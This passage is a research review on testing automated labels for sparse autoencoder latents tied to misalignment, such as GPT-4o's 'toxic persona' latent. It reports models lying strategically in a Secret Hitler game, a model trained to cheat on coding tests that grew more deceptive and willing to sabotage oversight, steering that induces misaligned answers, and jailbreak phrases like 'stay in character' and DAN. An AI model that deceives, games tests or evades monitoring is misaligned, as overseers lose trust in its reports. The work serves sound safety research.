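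Heap and colleagues' explanation is that a random model still treats a given word fairly consistently, so an SAE can find latents for single words, which are easy to label. They also measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens and found a difference that the average scores did not show. In random models, activation tended to be concentrated on one or a few tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, and some latents were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels.

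One latent from a fully random model shows how an explainer can add meaning. The latent's three strongest examples contain "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The explainer labeled it as nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. A model with random weights can't have learned that idea, so the idea must have come from the explainer. Similarly, a latent that tracks only the word "pathetic" could get a label about contempt, and the label might score well because the word usually appears in contemptuous texts.

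Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing meaningful in trained models. Their objection also applies less strongly to the latents in GPT-4o, because Wang and colleagues found no obvious link between the latents' names and the specific tokens that activate them. Steering with these latents also changed the model's behaviour in coherent ways, which is evidence a score can't provide.

### Scoring without reading the label

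The way researchers build a test can also reveal the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for 500 random latents from GPT-2 small. (This is a different Chen from Arditi's co-author.) Each active passage was a 17-token excerpt cut around the strongest activation, which fell on the ninth token in 91.3% of them. The marks nearly always included the ninth token in active passages and almost never did in inactive ones.

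Chen therefore tried a rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. A rule based only on the number of marks scored 0.969, because inactive passages averaged 3.6 marks and active ones 1.9. Neither rule uses the label, so each would give "toxic persona" and "cake recipes" the same score.

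The ninth-token rule's score is uncertain because Neuronpedia had not stored which tokens carried marks. Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version had produced them. If the marks in inactive passages were instead at random positions, the rule would score 0.880 and would no longer have a statistically clear lead. The counting rule does not depend on those positions.

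There is little sign that the language models used the ninth-token shortcut. Chen looked at the few items on which the shortcut gave the wrong answer: 11 active passages and five inactive ones for each of three scorers. Each scorer accepted nine or ten of the 11 active passages and rejected all five inactive ones. But the sample is small, and Chen could not determine whether the number of marks influenced the scorers.

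Chen also tested whether the way Neuronpedia cuts its passages changes which latents score best, using a decision rule fixed in advance. A commercial model called Jev produced simulation scores for 49 latents, first on Neuronpedia's excerpts and then on passages cut at random positions. The average fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the rankings stayed fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Chen concluded that harm to the rankings was "not shown". The test covered one scorer and one SAE, and the new passages were also longer, so the change in where passages were cut may not explain the whole drop in the average.

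The ranking of latents by detection score can depend on which example passages are drawn. When van der Ben and colleagues repeated the random draw, the ten or twenty highest-scoring latents overlapped between draws about as much as chance would predict. Average scores changed much less, so similar averages don't rule out large changes for individual latents.

To test the effect of a single evaluative word, one could score "hostile opposites" and "opposites" on the same texts and compare the results. Fuzzing would be a poor choice for this test. Van der Ben and colleagues found that when they paraphrased labels, only 24% to 27% of the variation in fuzzing scores came from stable differences between latents, compared with 82% to 93% for detection. A gap between two fuzzing scores could therefore come from the change in wording, even if the extra word didn't affect the label's accuracy.

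### When careful labels score badly

Parkhamchuk and Payne compared three sources of labels for 27 latents in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The first was Delphi, EleutherAI's standard labelling software. The second was an agent that could test its ideas on new texts, steer the model and revise its label. The third was a group of human interpretability experts, who could also test prompts and steer the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 powered both automated methods and scored the labels.

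| Source of labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

Parkhamchuk and Payne summarise the result as 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. The experts' figure is a detection score and the other two are averages, so the summary overstates the gap. The experts' average was still 16 points below Delphi's.

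The experts had tried to cover edge cases and state exactly where each latent was active. For one latent, Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% for detection. The human label also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Any text that fits Delphi's label also fits the human one, and random inactive texts would rarely contain the extra phrases, so the most likely explanation is that Haiku had trouble applying the longer description.

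The embedding scores support the same conclusion. A small model turns the label and the active and inactive texts into vectors, and the scores measure how similar the label is to each group of texts. This means no language model has to follow the label as an instruction. The experts were less than two points behind on this measure.

Parkhamchuk and Payne propose that these scores may have a ceiling because many latents have no clean description. Latents concentrated on one token had a best average score of 91.6%, compared with 76.7% for the most scattered ones. They also report that weaker activations, which make up over 98% of the total, look much noisier than the strongest.

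Parkhamchuk and Payne call the experts' result weak evidence for a ceiling, and even that seems too strong. If messy latents were limiting every method, careful human labels should have scored close to the automated ones. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label also beat both Delphi and the agent, so neither had reached the limit. Paulo and colleagues had earlier found that human labels scored about as well as those from Llama and Claude. The instructions may explain the difference, since Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts had to meet five standards of quality, including attention to edge cases.

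If a latent's scattered activity limits how high any label for it can score, a middling score is hard to interpret. A label at 75% might be a poor description or nearly the best one possible. The GPT-4o latents linked to misalignment probably have scattered activity, because it often extends over long passages.

If the limit comes from the scorer, choosing labels by score could make their tone less accurate. For example, "opposites and antonyms, including jailbreaks that request an opposite persona" describes Arditi and Chen's latent 33274 better than "jailbreak prompts" does, but the second label is easier to apply and could score higher if most of the active test texts were jailbreaks. Selecting by score also affected Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, which tried 45 rewordings on one latent to gain about 2%, without investigating any further.

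### The case for using the scores

The main argument for automated scores is their low cost. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that running detection or fuzzing on a million latents, with five passages each, would cost $125 with GPT-4o mini or $2,540 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Simulation would cost $4,700 or $96,000 with the same respective models. Van der Ben and colleagues criticise automated labelling and scoring, but they regard it as the most scalable approach available and recommend using it more carefully.

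Many wrong labels also score poorly. When Chen gave Jev labels belonging to other latents, Jev's average simulation score on the randomly cut passages fell from 0.331 to 0.013. The score for an open model with 8 billion parameters fell from 0.194 to 0.019. Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether scores rank correct labels above incorrect ones for neurons whose function they already knew. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing is near 0, correlation averaged 0.88 and balanced accuracy averaged 0.80.

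These checks mostly compare a correct label with an unrelated one. An evaluative label is more likely to be partly right, naming the correct subject but adding an unsupported judgment. Adding "hostile" to the label "opposites" may therefore leave its score unchanged, though replacing the label with "cake recipes" should lower it sharply.

Cost is hardly a constraint for a short list of latents. At EleutherAI's 2024 prices for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, running detection on 200 texts for each of the ten OpenAI latents would have cost about a dollar. Finding or writing inactive texts that are hostile enough to test the label would be harder.

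## Held-out texts and models that test whether a label is right

A label also implies a prediction about texts its writer never saw. If latent #10 in GPT-4o represents a "toxic persona", it should be more active on new prompts that describe such a character than on equally toxic prompts without one. Wang and colleagues tested part of this prediction on jailbreak prompts, and other researchers have developed methods that would test the rest.

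### The persona-jailbreak test

Wang and colleagues tested latent #10 on 15,000 real jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset for training chatbots. They measured how well the latent's peak activation on a prompt identified those that o3-mini had classed as persona jailbreaks. The AUROC was 0.96 against the ordinary instructions and 0.93 against the other jailbreaks.

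AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is here the probability that a random persona jailbreak has a higher peak activation than a random prompt from the comparison group, with a tie counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For example, if three persona jailbreaks have peaks of 9, 7 and 4, and two comparison prompts have peaks of 5 and 1, the persona jailbreak is higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

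The AUROC of 0.93 against other jailbreaks is better evidence for the word "persona" than the 0.96 against ordinary instructions, because any latent that responds to jailbreaks in general would separate them from ordinary instructions. But AUROC depends only on the order of the activations, so the latent could be quite active on the other jailbreaks and still score 0.93.

Prompt length may also explain some of the separation. The grader was supposed to say yes only if the prompt described the persona "in detail", which favours long prompts. A long prompt also gives the latent more tokens on which to reach a high peak. Comparing prompts of similar length would show how much this matters.

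The test also lacks three controls: harmless role-play, toxic text without a character, and polite text with a harmful aim.

### A fuller set of test texts

Those controls come from separately varying whether the text has a persona, whether its tone is hostile, and whether its aim is harmful, which gives eight kinds of text. The table uses invented examples to show where a latent should be active under each of four candidate labels. "Toxic persona" here means a character who is hostile, harmful or both.

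| Persona | Tone | Aim | Example | "role-play" | "hostile speech" | "harmful intent" | "toxic persona" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Hostile | Harmful | Warlord who curses the user while explaining how to poison a well | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Hostile | Harmless | Drill sergeant who insults the user's press-ups | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Neutral | Harmful | Courteous butler who explains how to poison a guest | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
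| Yes | Neutral | Harmless | Pirate who recommends a chowder | Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Hostile | Harmful | Abusive demand for ways to wreck a rival's car | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | Hostile | Harmless | Furious complaint about a late parcel | No | Yes | No | No |
| No | Neutral | Harmful | Polite request for help forging a prescription | No | No | Yes | No |
| No | Neutral | Harmless | Question about boiling an egg | No | No | No | No |

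The labels "role-play" and "toxic persona" make different predictions only for the pirate example, so the jailbreak test supports both equally. The test is evidence against "harmful intent" alone, but it provides less evidence about "hostile speech" because nobody sorted the prompts by tone.

Activations vary in strength, so researchers would compare averages. If the latent averaged 7 on the warlord texts, 6 on the pirate texts and 0 on the egg questions, role-play would explain most of its activity. If it averaged 0.5 on the pirate texts instead, the label "toxic persona" would be much more convincing. Extra texts in which a reporter quotes an offensive speaker to condemn the remark would test whether the latent responds to the speaker or to the criticism.

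Three chat passages that Wang and colleagues reproduce for latent #10 already fit some of these rows. In one, a chatbot plays a career counsellor who ignores ethics and the law. The counsellor is businesslike and friendly, so the passage fits the butler's row and suggests that the latent doesn't need a hostile tone. In the other two, users ask for toxic or more offensive text, and no character is visible. Those passages start partway through, so an earlier message could have introduced one. If none did, they are evidence that the latent doesn't need a persona either.

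The tone comparison works best when the subject stays the same, because topic alone then can't explain a difference in the results. *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) used sets of three sentences, such as one about being accepted into a PhD programme, one about being rejected, and a neutral one about receiving an email from it. In 69% to 85% of the sets, depending on the model, good news made a small language model more likely to continue with words like "congratulations" than the neutral version did, and bad news made it less likely.

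Venkatesh measured next-word probabilities and did not use SAE latents, but researchers could record a latent's activation on the same kind of triplet. They would need different sentences for hostility, because a rejection is unpleasant news even when worded calmly. For example, one version of a complaint might say the parcel is late again, and another might add "you useless clowns". The choice of layer could also matter, because in Venkatesh's three models bad news had its largest effect 14% to 27% of the way through the layers and good news at 53% to 66%.

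A similar approach can separate the speaker from the wording. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same response twice, once after the speaker was described as dangerously reckless and once after the same speaker was described as carefully cautious. The response tokens were identical, so any difference in their activations had to come from the description. Nadaf repeated this in four subject areas, extracted the directions that the areas shared, and did the same for differences in style. About 82% of the persona subspace lay outside the style subspace. The 18% overlap is far more than two random subspaces would have, so persona and style are distinct but related in this model. The experiment used one model and no SAE labels, and it contrasted reckless with cautious speakers, so it doesn't show that "toxic persona"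 is the right name for any latent.

### New texts that resemble the old ones

A label such as "harmful requests" suggests that the latent is active on harmful requests generally. Its top-activating texts can't show this, because they exclude every harmful request on which the latent was inactive. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages on which a latent was active and had it write 10 similar ones. They defined the latent's sensitivity as the share of new passages that activated it.

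They deliberately left the label out of the prompt. In early trials, adding an automated label made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too general. If texts written from the examples activate a latent but texts written from its label don't, the label is probably at fault. If neither kind does, the latent may activate on only some of the texts that people would group together.

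Tian and colleagues applied the method to an SAE with about a million latents for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with standard interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they failed to activate on at least half of the new texts. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. People who didn't know where each text came from rated 79% of the missed texts indistinguishable from the originals. They gave the same rating to 83% of real activating texts, so poor imitation doesn't explain the misses.

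The 6% may not apply to latents like #10. Tian and colleagues left out latents that activated too rarely or that often failed to activate on excerpts of about 21 tokens. Together, these two filters excluded 79% of the latents in SAEs of this size. Many of the OpenAI latents track properties of long passages and might not have passed the filters. Testing them would require longer texts, ideally several hundred texts for each row of the table above.

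Paraphrasing is another way to make new texts. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 SAEs that keep only the k most active latents on each input, then checked whether the latents active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. The share of rare latents that stayed active fell from 64.5% with k at 32 to 49.7% with k at 128, while common latents were much more stable.

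Much of this loss happens because a small change in wording can move another latent ahead of one just inside the top k, which then drops out. Among the active latents closest to the cutoff, 94.1% were no longer active in the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it.

If a latent is active on a rude refusal and inactive on a polite paraphrase, the change in tone may be responsible, or the latent may simply have been close to the cutoff. A second paraphrase that is as rude as the original would help distinguish these explanations. Comparing the size of the activations would also help, because a fall from 12 to 2 is informative even though the latent is active both times.

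### Counterexamples

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) found that sentences that don't activate a latent expose faulty labels more effectively when they are chosen for their similarity to sentences that do. They also report that automated labels tend to be too broad.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan show how much the choice matters. A scorer used each label to rank active texts above inactive ones, which were either random or hard negatives that activate a similar latent. For randomly chosen latents in ordinary SAEs, the average AUROC across eight models was:

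| Explainer and scorer | Random inactive texts | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen explains, Mistral scores | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Mistral explains, Qwen scores | 0.76 | 0.68 |

The score fell in every model. A score of 0.68 means the scorer ranks the active text higher about two times in three, so these labels contain some information but often fail to distinguish a latent from its neighbours.

The same study also tested labels for the 100 latents in each SAE whose removal most harmed the model's predictions. In GPT-2, three Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen's labels for these latents had AUROCs of only 0.47 to 0.57 against random texts, compared with 0.72 to 0.81 for randomly chosen latents. The gap was small or absent in Llama and the Gemma models. Misalignment researchers who choose latents by their effects use a different measure of effect, so their labels may not have this problem,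 but an influential latent is not necessarily easy to label.

The closest precedent for testing a label like "toxic persona" is work on the label "reasoning". Researchers often give this label to the latents whose activations differ most between step-by-step reasoning and other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that some of these latents respond only to words that often accompany reasoning, such as "wait".

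They use a simplified model to explain why an SAE might favour such words:

h = a v + b g

Here h is the activation vector, v is the direction for the cue word, and g is everything else about the reasoning, spread over many directions because people can express the same argument in many ways. The numbers a and b set the size of each part. A penalty on the size of each coefficient shrinks large coefficients and sets small ones to zero. Suppose it removes every coefficient below 0.2. A cue with a coefficient of 1 remains, but if the rest of the reasoning has the same total length and is spread evenly over 100 directions, each of its coefficients is 0.1 and all of them become zero. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the top k latents. They present the model as motivation for their experiments because it leaves out how SAEs train.

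For the experiments, they set three requirements for a genuine reasoning latent. It must be more active on reasoning than on other text, stay inactive on other text that contains words typical of reasoning, and stay active when someone rewords the reasoning. They tested the top 100 candidates in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

First, they inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each candidate into text without reasoning. This was enough to activate 45% to 90% of the candidates, depending on the combination. For each of the rest, a language model wrote text that activated the latent but contained no reasoning, and reworded reasoning so that it no longer activated the latent. No candidate met all three requirements.

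This is strong evidence against calling a latent a "reasoning" latent just because it is more active on reasoning. The rewording test is less decisive, because Huang and colleagues' results suggest that a latent can fail to activate on a paraphrase for reasons unrelated to its meaning. A determined search might also find counterexamples to almost any label. Running the same search on latents with uncontroversial labels, such as one for a famous bridge, would show what failure rate is normal.

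The three requirements are easy to apply to personas. Researchers could insert stock jailbreak phrases such as "stay in character" into a recipe and see whether latent #10 becomes active. They could then rewrite a persona jailbreak without those phrases and see whether the latent stays active. Latent #10 might do better on these tests than the reasoning latents, because its activity isn't obviously tied to specific tokens.

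### "Deception" latents when a model lies

A label can be right about texts and still mislead someone who uses it to monitor a model's behaviour. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game based on Secret Hitler, in which players hide which side they are on. Each model was given a transcript in which it was the secret leader of the Fascists. The transcript stopped when the other players were demanding to know the model's allegiance and a lie offered the best chance of winning. All 38 models lied at least once.

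The researchers then checked several Gemma latents whose automated labels suggested dishonesty. Those labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the lies. Only the latent labelled "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active.

DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that automated labels fail to capture strategic dishonesty. The labels may still accurately describe the texts they were based on. A latent that activates on stories of betrayal can be correctly labeled "deception and betrayal", yet it need not activate when a model falsely writes "I am a Liberal", because that sentence looks honest. The error is assuming that a latent active on texts about deception will also be active when the model deceives.

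The one label that worked, "secrecy", is also the least condemning of the five. It describes a situation in which a player has something to hide, while "betrayal" and "manipulation" imply that somebody did wrong. One latent is weak evidence, but this fits the wider concern that a harsh label can attract a safety researcher's attention without being the most useful one.

In a separate test on insider trading, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels and compared whole activation patterns. These patterns separated cases where a Llama model made an illegal trade from cases where it refused. Some of the latents that differed most had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns", so the separation may reflect how much the text is about carrying out a trade. The researchers call their results preliminary, and some models played the game only two or three times.

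### Fine-tuned models as a test

Researchers can also test a latent on models they did not use to select it. Wang and colleagues compared the change in latent #10's activation across models they had fine-tuned on good and bad data. This change perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. However, they had used nine of the misaligned models to select the latent, so the models trained on correct or subtly wrong data are the fairer test.

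This result supports using the latent as a detector, but it adds little support for either word in its name, because the separation would be the same under any label, including "latent #10".

The cases in which the latent and the misalignment score disagree are more informative about the name:

- A version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests scored 0% on the main misalignment test, yet latent #10 was more active in it than in a similar model trained without cheating. It was less active than in the broadly misaligned models.

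- When only 5% of the training data was insecure code or bad health advice, the latent's activation already rose substantially, while the misalignment score was still 0%.

- When Wang and colleagues retrained an insecure-code model on correct health advice, its misalignment fell to 0.5%. The latent's activation also fell, but not to its original level.

- Some models trained on human-written answers gave misaligned answers without much activity in latent #10. These models were often incoherent, and their answers were less malicious than those of models trained on synthetic bad advice. One suggested urinating on the lawn to assert dominance over a neighbour.

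Wang and colleagues suggest that the latent could serve as an early warning, which fits the first two cases. The cheating model became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, so the latent was detecting a real change. But "toxic" describes that change poorly, because the model's answers on the main test contained no clear malice. The latent may respond to a wider range of bad conduct than its name suggests, or it may become active before the model's answers turn toxic. It may also miss some toxic behavior, since occasional nasty answers from the human-data models weren't enough to activate it strongly.

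Results from smaller models call for more caution. In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, the latents that Arditi and Chen chose also grew stronger after training on good medical advice. A rise in a latent labelled "evil persona" therefore doesn't show on its own that a model has become misaligned. It supports the label only if it is larger than the rise in a model fine-tuned on similar but harmless data. Both studies made this comparison and found that the chosen latents rose more after bad advice.

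The bad-advice models also provide some evidence about tone, because the wrong answers in their training data are calm. One assures a user with frequent nosebleeds that more time in the sauna will help and that they don't need a doctor. When Wang and colleagues measured activations on examples like these, latent #10 was still among the 100 latents that had increased most. It can therefore become more active on text without hostile language, which counts against the label "hostile speech" and fits better with a label describing a harmful or irresponsible speaker.

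A more direct test would be to fine-tune one model to give good advice rudely and another to give dangerous advice politely. If latent #10's activation rose mainly in the rude model, "toxic" would be the better label, but if it rose mainly in the polite one, the label should refer to harm.

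## Steering, ablation and labels written from model outputs

When researchers steer a model with a latent and the model starts giving malicious answers, they learn that the latent affects behaviour, but not whether its label explains the effect. The model would give the same answers whatever the latent was called. To test the label, researchers have to compare the model's behaviour with what they would expect under that label and under rival labels.

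### Labels that predict activity but not effects

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the labels that Bills and colleagues had published for neurons in GPT-2 XL, checking them separately against the neurons' activity and their effects. For activity, they took 300 neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. They found that 64% of the words that fitted a label activated its neuron, and 50% of the words that activated a neuron fitted its label.

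Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested whether neurons have the effects their labels imply by swapping the activations of groups of neurons between prompts. Suppose one neuron is labeled "years". The model reads "The year after 2023 is", but they give the neuron the value it had when the model read "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer "2001". On most tasks, swapping neurons chosen by their labels changed the answer about as often as swapping random neurons. Swapping neurons whose activation closely followed the relevant words changed it much more often, so the labels had missed influential neurons.

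A latent's activity can be a poor guide to its effect because the effect depends on the layers after the SAE. If someone replaced all those layers, the top-activating texts and any label written from them would stay the same, while the effect of steering could change completely. This holds even though SAE latents may do better than neurons and explainers have improved since 2023.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a related result. Let F(x) be the model's output for activations x, and define a rival function

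F′(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

where x₁ is one observed activation vector and ζ is at right angles to every difference between observed activation vectors. The added term is zero for all the observed data, so F and F′ fit the data equally well. But if steering adds a vector u that isn't a combination of those differences, the two functions disagree about its effect by ζ · u, which can be any number. Observed activations and outputs alone therefore can't show whether steering will raise or lower the output. Researchers who have the model can find out by steering it or by calculating gradients.

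A latent's activity is often a poor guide to its effect on the model's output, as Arad, Mueller and Belinkov found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025). They gave each latent they tested in two Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score, both based on the 20 tokens that the logit lens lists for it. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that appear on the list. The output score measures how much strong steering promotes the listed tokens after the neutral prompt "In my experience,". Few latents scored highly on both.

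One latent that is active on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Strong steering with it only made the model repeat "school". Another latent, which promotes "hair", had a low input score and a high output score, and moderate steering with it produced a sensible sentence about a girl's messy hair. When Arad and colleagues discarded latents with low output scores, steering results improved two- to threefold.

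Both scores tend to be low in the middle layers, where researchers have found most of the latents linked to misalignment. A latent with a low output score there may still act through later layers in ways that a list of 20 tokens doesn't capture.

### Choosing latents by their labels

A label may still help researchers find influential latents. The most direct evidence comes from *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, by Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues. They fine-tuned each of four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and separately on good advice in the same field. Comparing the two versions cancels out changes that any training in that field would cause.

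For each field, they took the 200 latents that were most active in the harmful version relative to the good one. They then read the labels and chose 25 to 39 latents per model, prioritizing those with labels about jailbreaks, harm, manipulation or sarcasm and those that ranked highly in several fields.

Vetter and colleagues steered well-behaved models with each latent and sampled 30 answers to each of eight questions. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers. A latent's best rate is the highest share of misaligned answers at any steering strength that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%, the same limit Wang and colleagues used. As a baseline, Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 latents per model, chosen at random from the same pool of shifted latents.

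| Model | Latents chosen | Induced misalignment | Highest best rate | Average best rate, chosen | Average best rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | not given | not given |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 36% | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 3.28% | 0.20% |

This is good evidence that the labels carry information about the latents' effects. The random latents had also become more active in the harmful models, yet they almost never made a model misbehave coherently. Choosing by label raised the average best rate by 3.27 percentage points across the three models, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.97 to 4.70.

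The labels are still far from reliable, since 101 of the 126 chosen latents did not induce misalignment. The effects were also more uneven than the averages suggest. The 16 effective latents in Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen account for more than four fifths of the total effect in their models.

The size of the activation shift did not predict the effect. In Gemma 2, "Sarcastic Praise" ranked fourth, fourth and fifth in the three fields, but its best rate was 10%, while "Megalomaniacal Declarations" ranked 174th, 74th and 330th and had a best rate of 36%.

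The harshness of a label was not a dependable guide to the effect either. The table compares latents within the same model:

| Model | Milder label | Best rate | Harsher label | Best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Emphatic Discourse Framing | 15.0% | Deceptive Entrapment Tactics | 7.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Informal Expressive Register | 11.7% | Lethal Force Advocacy | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic Praise | 24.6% | DAN Bypass Safety | 7.1% |

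"DAN", short for "Do Anything Now", is a well-known jailbreak character. These pairs are selected examples, and the strongest latent in the study has one of the harshest labels, "Harmful Jailbreak Persona". But the pairs show that a latent with a mild label can have a substantial effect. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their selection was subjective and may have missed latents whose labels don't sound misaligned.

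The same latent can also have labels with quite different tones. "Propagandistic Praise" is Llama latent 130649, which also appears in Arditi and Chen's list. GPT-5 described it as over-the-top praise and grandiose titles, while Claude's earlier label mentions supremacist language, extremist rhetoric and hate speech. Someone searching for "hate speech" could therefore find this latent in one list and miss it in the other. The two explainers may have worked from different texts, so the difference doesn't show that Claude writes harsher labels than GPT-5.

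Effective latents in the same model also had different effects on its output. On one prompt, steering Gemma 2 with each of its three strongest latents in turn produced a fantasy of worldwide worship, strict rules about gender, and a call for collective action. The misalignment rate counts all three as the same kind of failure. The latents' labels describe the differences fairly well, which is stronger evidence for the labels than the rate alone.

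### A control matched for tone

Vetter and colleagues did not test latents whose labels were equally unpleasant but unrelated to misalignment, so their results fit two explanations. Labels about jailbreaks and manipulation may identify latents that cause those behaviours, or latents with unpleasant labels may generally push a model towards unpleasant text, which the grader then counts as misaligned.

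The second explanation remains possible because the grader's instructions say that the model might be harmful and stress the importance of not missing harmful cases. The near-zero rates for random latents show that the grader did not flag everything as harmful, but most random latents probably don't make answers sound grim.

The evidence on tone is mixed. In Gemma 2, steering a model that was misaligned after medical training towards "Polite uncertainty markers" cut its misalignment rate from 27.5% to 1.25%. The politeness could have prevented harmful advice or made it look better to the grader. However, the "sad news" latent in GPT-4o made misaligned models behave better despite its gloomy content.

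A direct test would use four groups of latents:

| Tone of label | Related to misalignment? | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Yes | Cruel characters who manipulate their victims |
| Negative | No | Obituaries and crop failures |
| Neutral | Yes | Instructions to set aside earlier rules |
| Neutral | No | Train timetables |

People who haven't seen the steering results would rate each label's tone and, separately, its connection with misalignment. Researchers would then pair manipulation labels with disaster labels of similar tone. If only the manipulation latents made the model misbehave, the effect would depend on the label's subject rather than its tone. If both kinds did, the original result would depend at least partly on unpleasant tone. A fifth group with labels about praise would be worth adding because the "Propagandistic Praise" latent had a strong effect.

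The groups also need to match in ways unrelated to their labels, such as how often the latents are active and how much fine-tuning shifted them. According to *Look Before You Steer* (2026), latents whose directions have many close neighbours can change behaviour at lower steering strengths, because steering also affects the neighbours. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) investigates whether properties such as a latent's direction and activity can predict unwanted effects before the latent is used for steering. Screening latents this way reduced side effects in new contexts, although the kind of side effect it reduced varied between models.

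Random directions would be a useful extra comparison. However, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) that random directions reduced the variety of a model's vocabulary by about a third when they distorted its activations as much as the latents did. A fair comparison should therefore match the amount of distortion as well as the steering strength.

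The number of latents needed depends on the size of the difference. If 20% of the manipulation latents and 2% of the disaster latents induced misalignment, about 45 per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Distinguishing 20% from 10% would take about 200 per group. At the speeds that Vetter and colleagues report for their smaller models, testing 90 latents at five strengths would take 300 to 675 hours of computing.

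### Removing latents

Ablation removes a latent's contribution, which tests whether a misaligned model depends on it. Arditi and Chen set the activations of their ten chosen latents to zero at a single layer in misaligned versions of Llama and Qwen. They sampled 64 answers to each of eight open-ended questions. Misaligned answers became significantly less common but did not disappear, and the models stayed coherent.

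Arditi and Chen removed all ten latents at once, so the result can't show which labels are right. Llama's ten include the "opposite" latent and another for nonsense, which made the model recommend folding a paper clip 17 times to open a rift in time. Arditi and Chen also don't describe a comparison with removing ten random latents, so some of the improvement could come from disturbing the layer.

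The multiple-choice measure is weaker evidence than the ablation, partly because a model's preference for the letter A can distort it. Asking each question again with the options swapped would largely cancel this effect. The measure also uses the largest change at any permitted strength, which could give high scores to latents with erratic effects. Even a perfect version would provide little evidence about the label, since a model that chooses to keep a lost wallet might be greedy, contrary or sarcastic.

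Vetter and colleagues subtracted the directions of individual latents from misaligned models. A latent that was good at inducing misalignment was not always good at reducing it. In Gemma 3, "AI Colonization Briefing" had the lowest best rate of inducing misalignment among the nine effective latents, at 4.4%. Yet subtracting it reduced misalignment after medical training from 35% to 4.2%, the largest reduction of the nine. "Infidelity Advice Detector" had a best rate twice as high, but subtracting it reduced misalignment only to 29%.

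Saying that a latent "controls misalignment" could mean either that adding it produces bad behaviour or that a misaligned model relies on it. The latent's label describes neither relationship, so researchers have to measure both.

### Attribution

Testing millions of latents one by one is too expensive, so researchers need a cheaper estimate of their effects. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used attribution, which estimates how much a latent's direction contributed to an answer the model actually gave. Let L be the model's loss on that answer, which is higher when the model considers the answer less likely. The exact effect of replacing the activation along a latent's direction with its average value is

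ΔL = L(with the average value) − L(with the actual value)

Calculating this exactly requires a separate run for every latent. Attribution replaces it with a first-order approximation:

ΔL ≈ −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation vector on a token, ā is its average over many prompts, d is the latent's direction, and g is the gradient, which measures how the loss changes as a changes. One calculation of g is enough for all the latents. If g · d is −0.2 and the activation along d is 3 above average, returning the activation to average would raise the loss by an estimated 0.6 and make the answer less likely.

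The approximation works only if the gradient stays roughly constant between the actual and average values. If the gradient is near zero at the actual value, the estimate is too, even if replacing that value with the average would change the answer considerably.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared two sets of 100 latents by steering with them. The first set had the largest attribution difference between bad and good answers, and the second had the largest activation difference between a misaligned model and a well-behaved one. The attribution set had a larger average effect and included more latents that could increase or reduce misalignment. They found the same in a model that endorsed users' beliefs too readily, using 148 pairs of answers.

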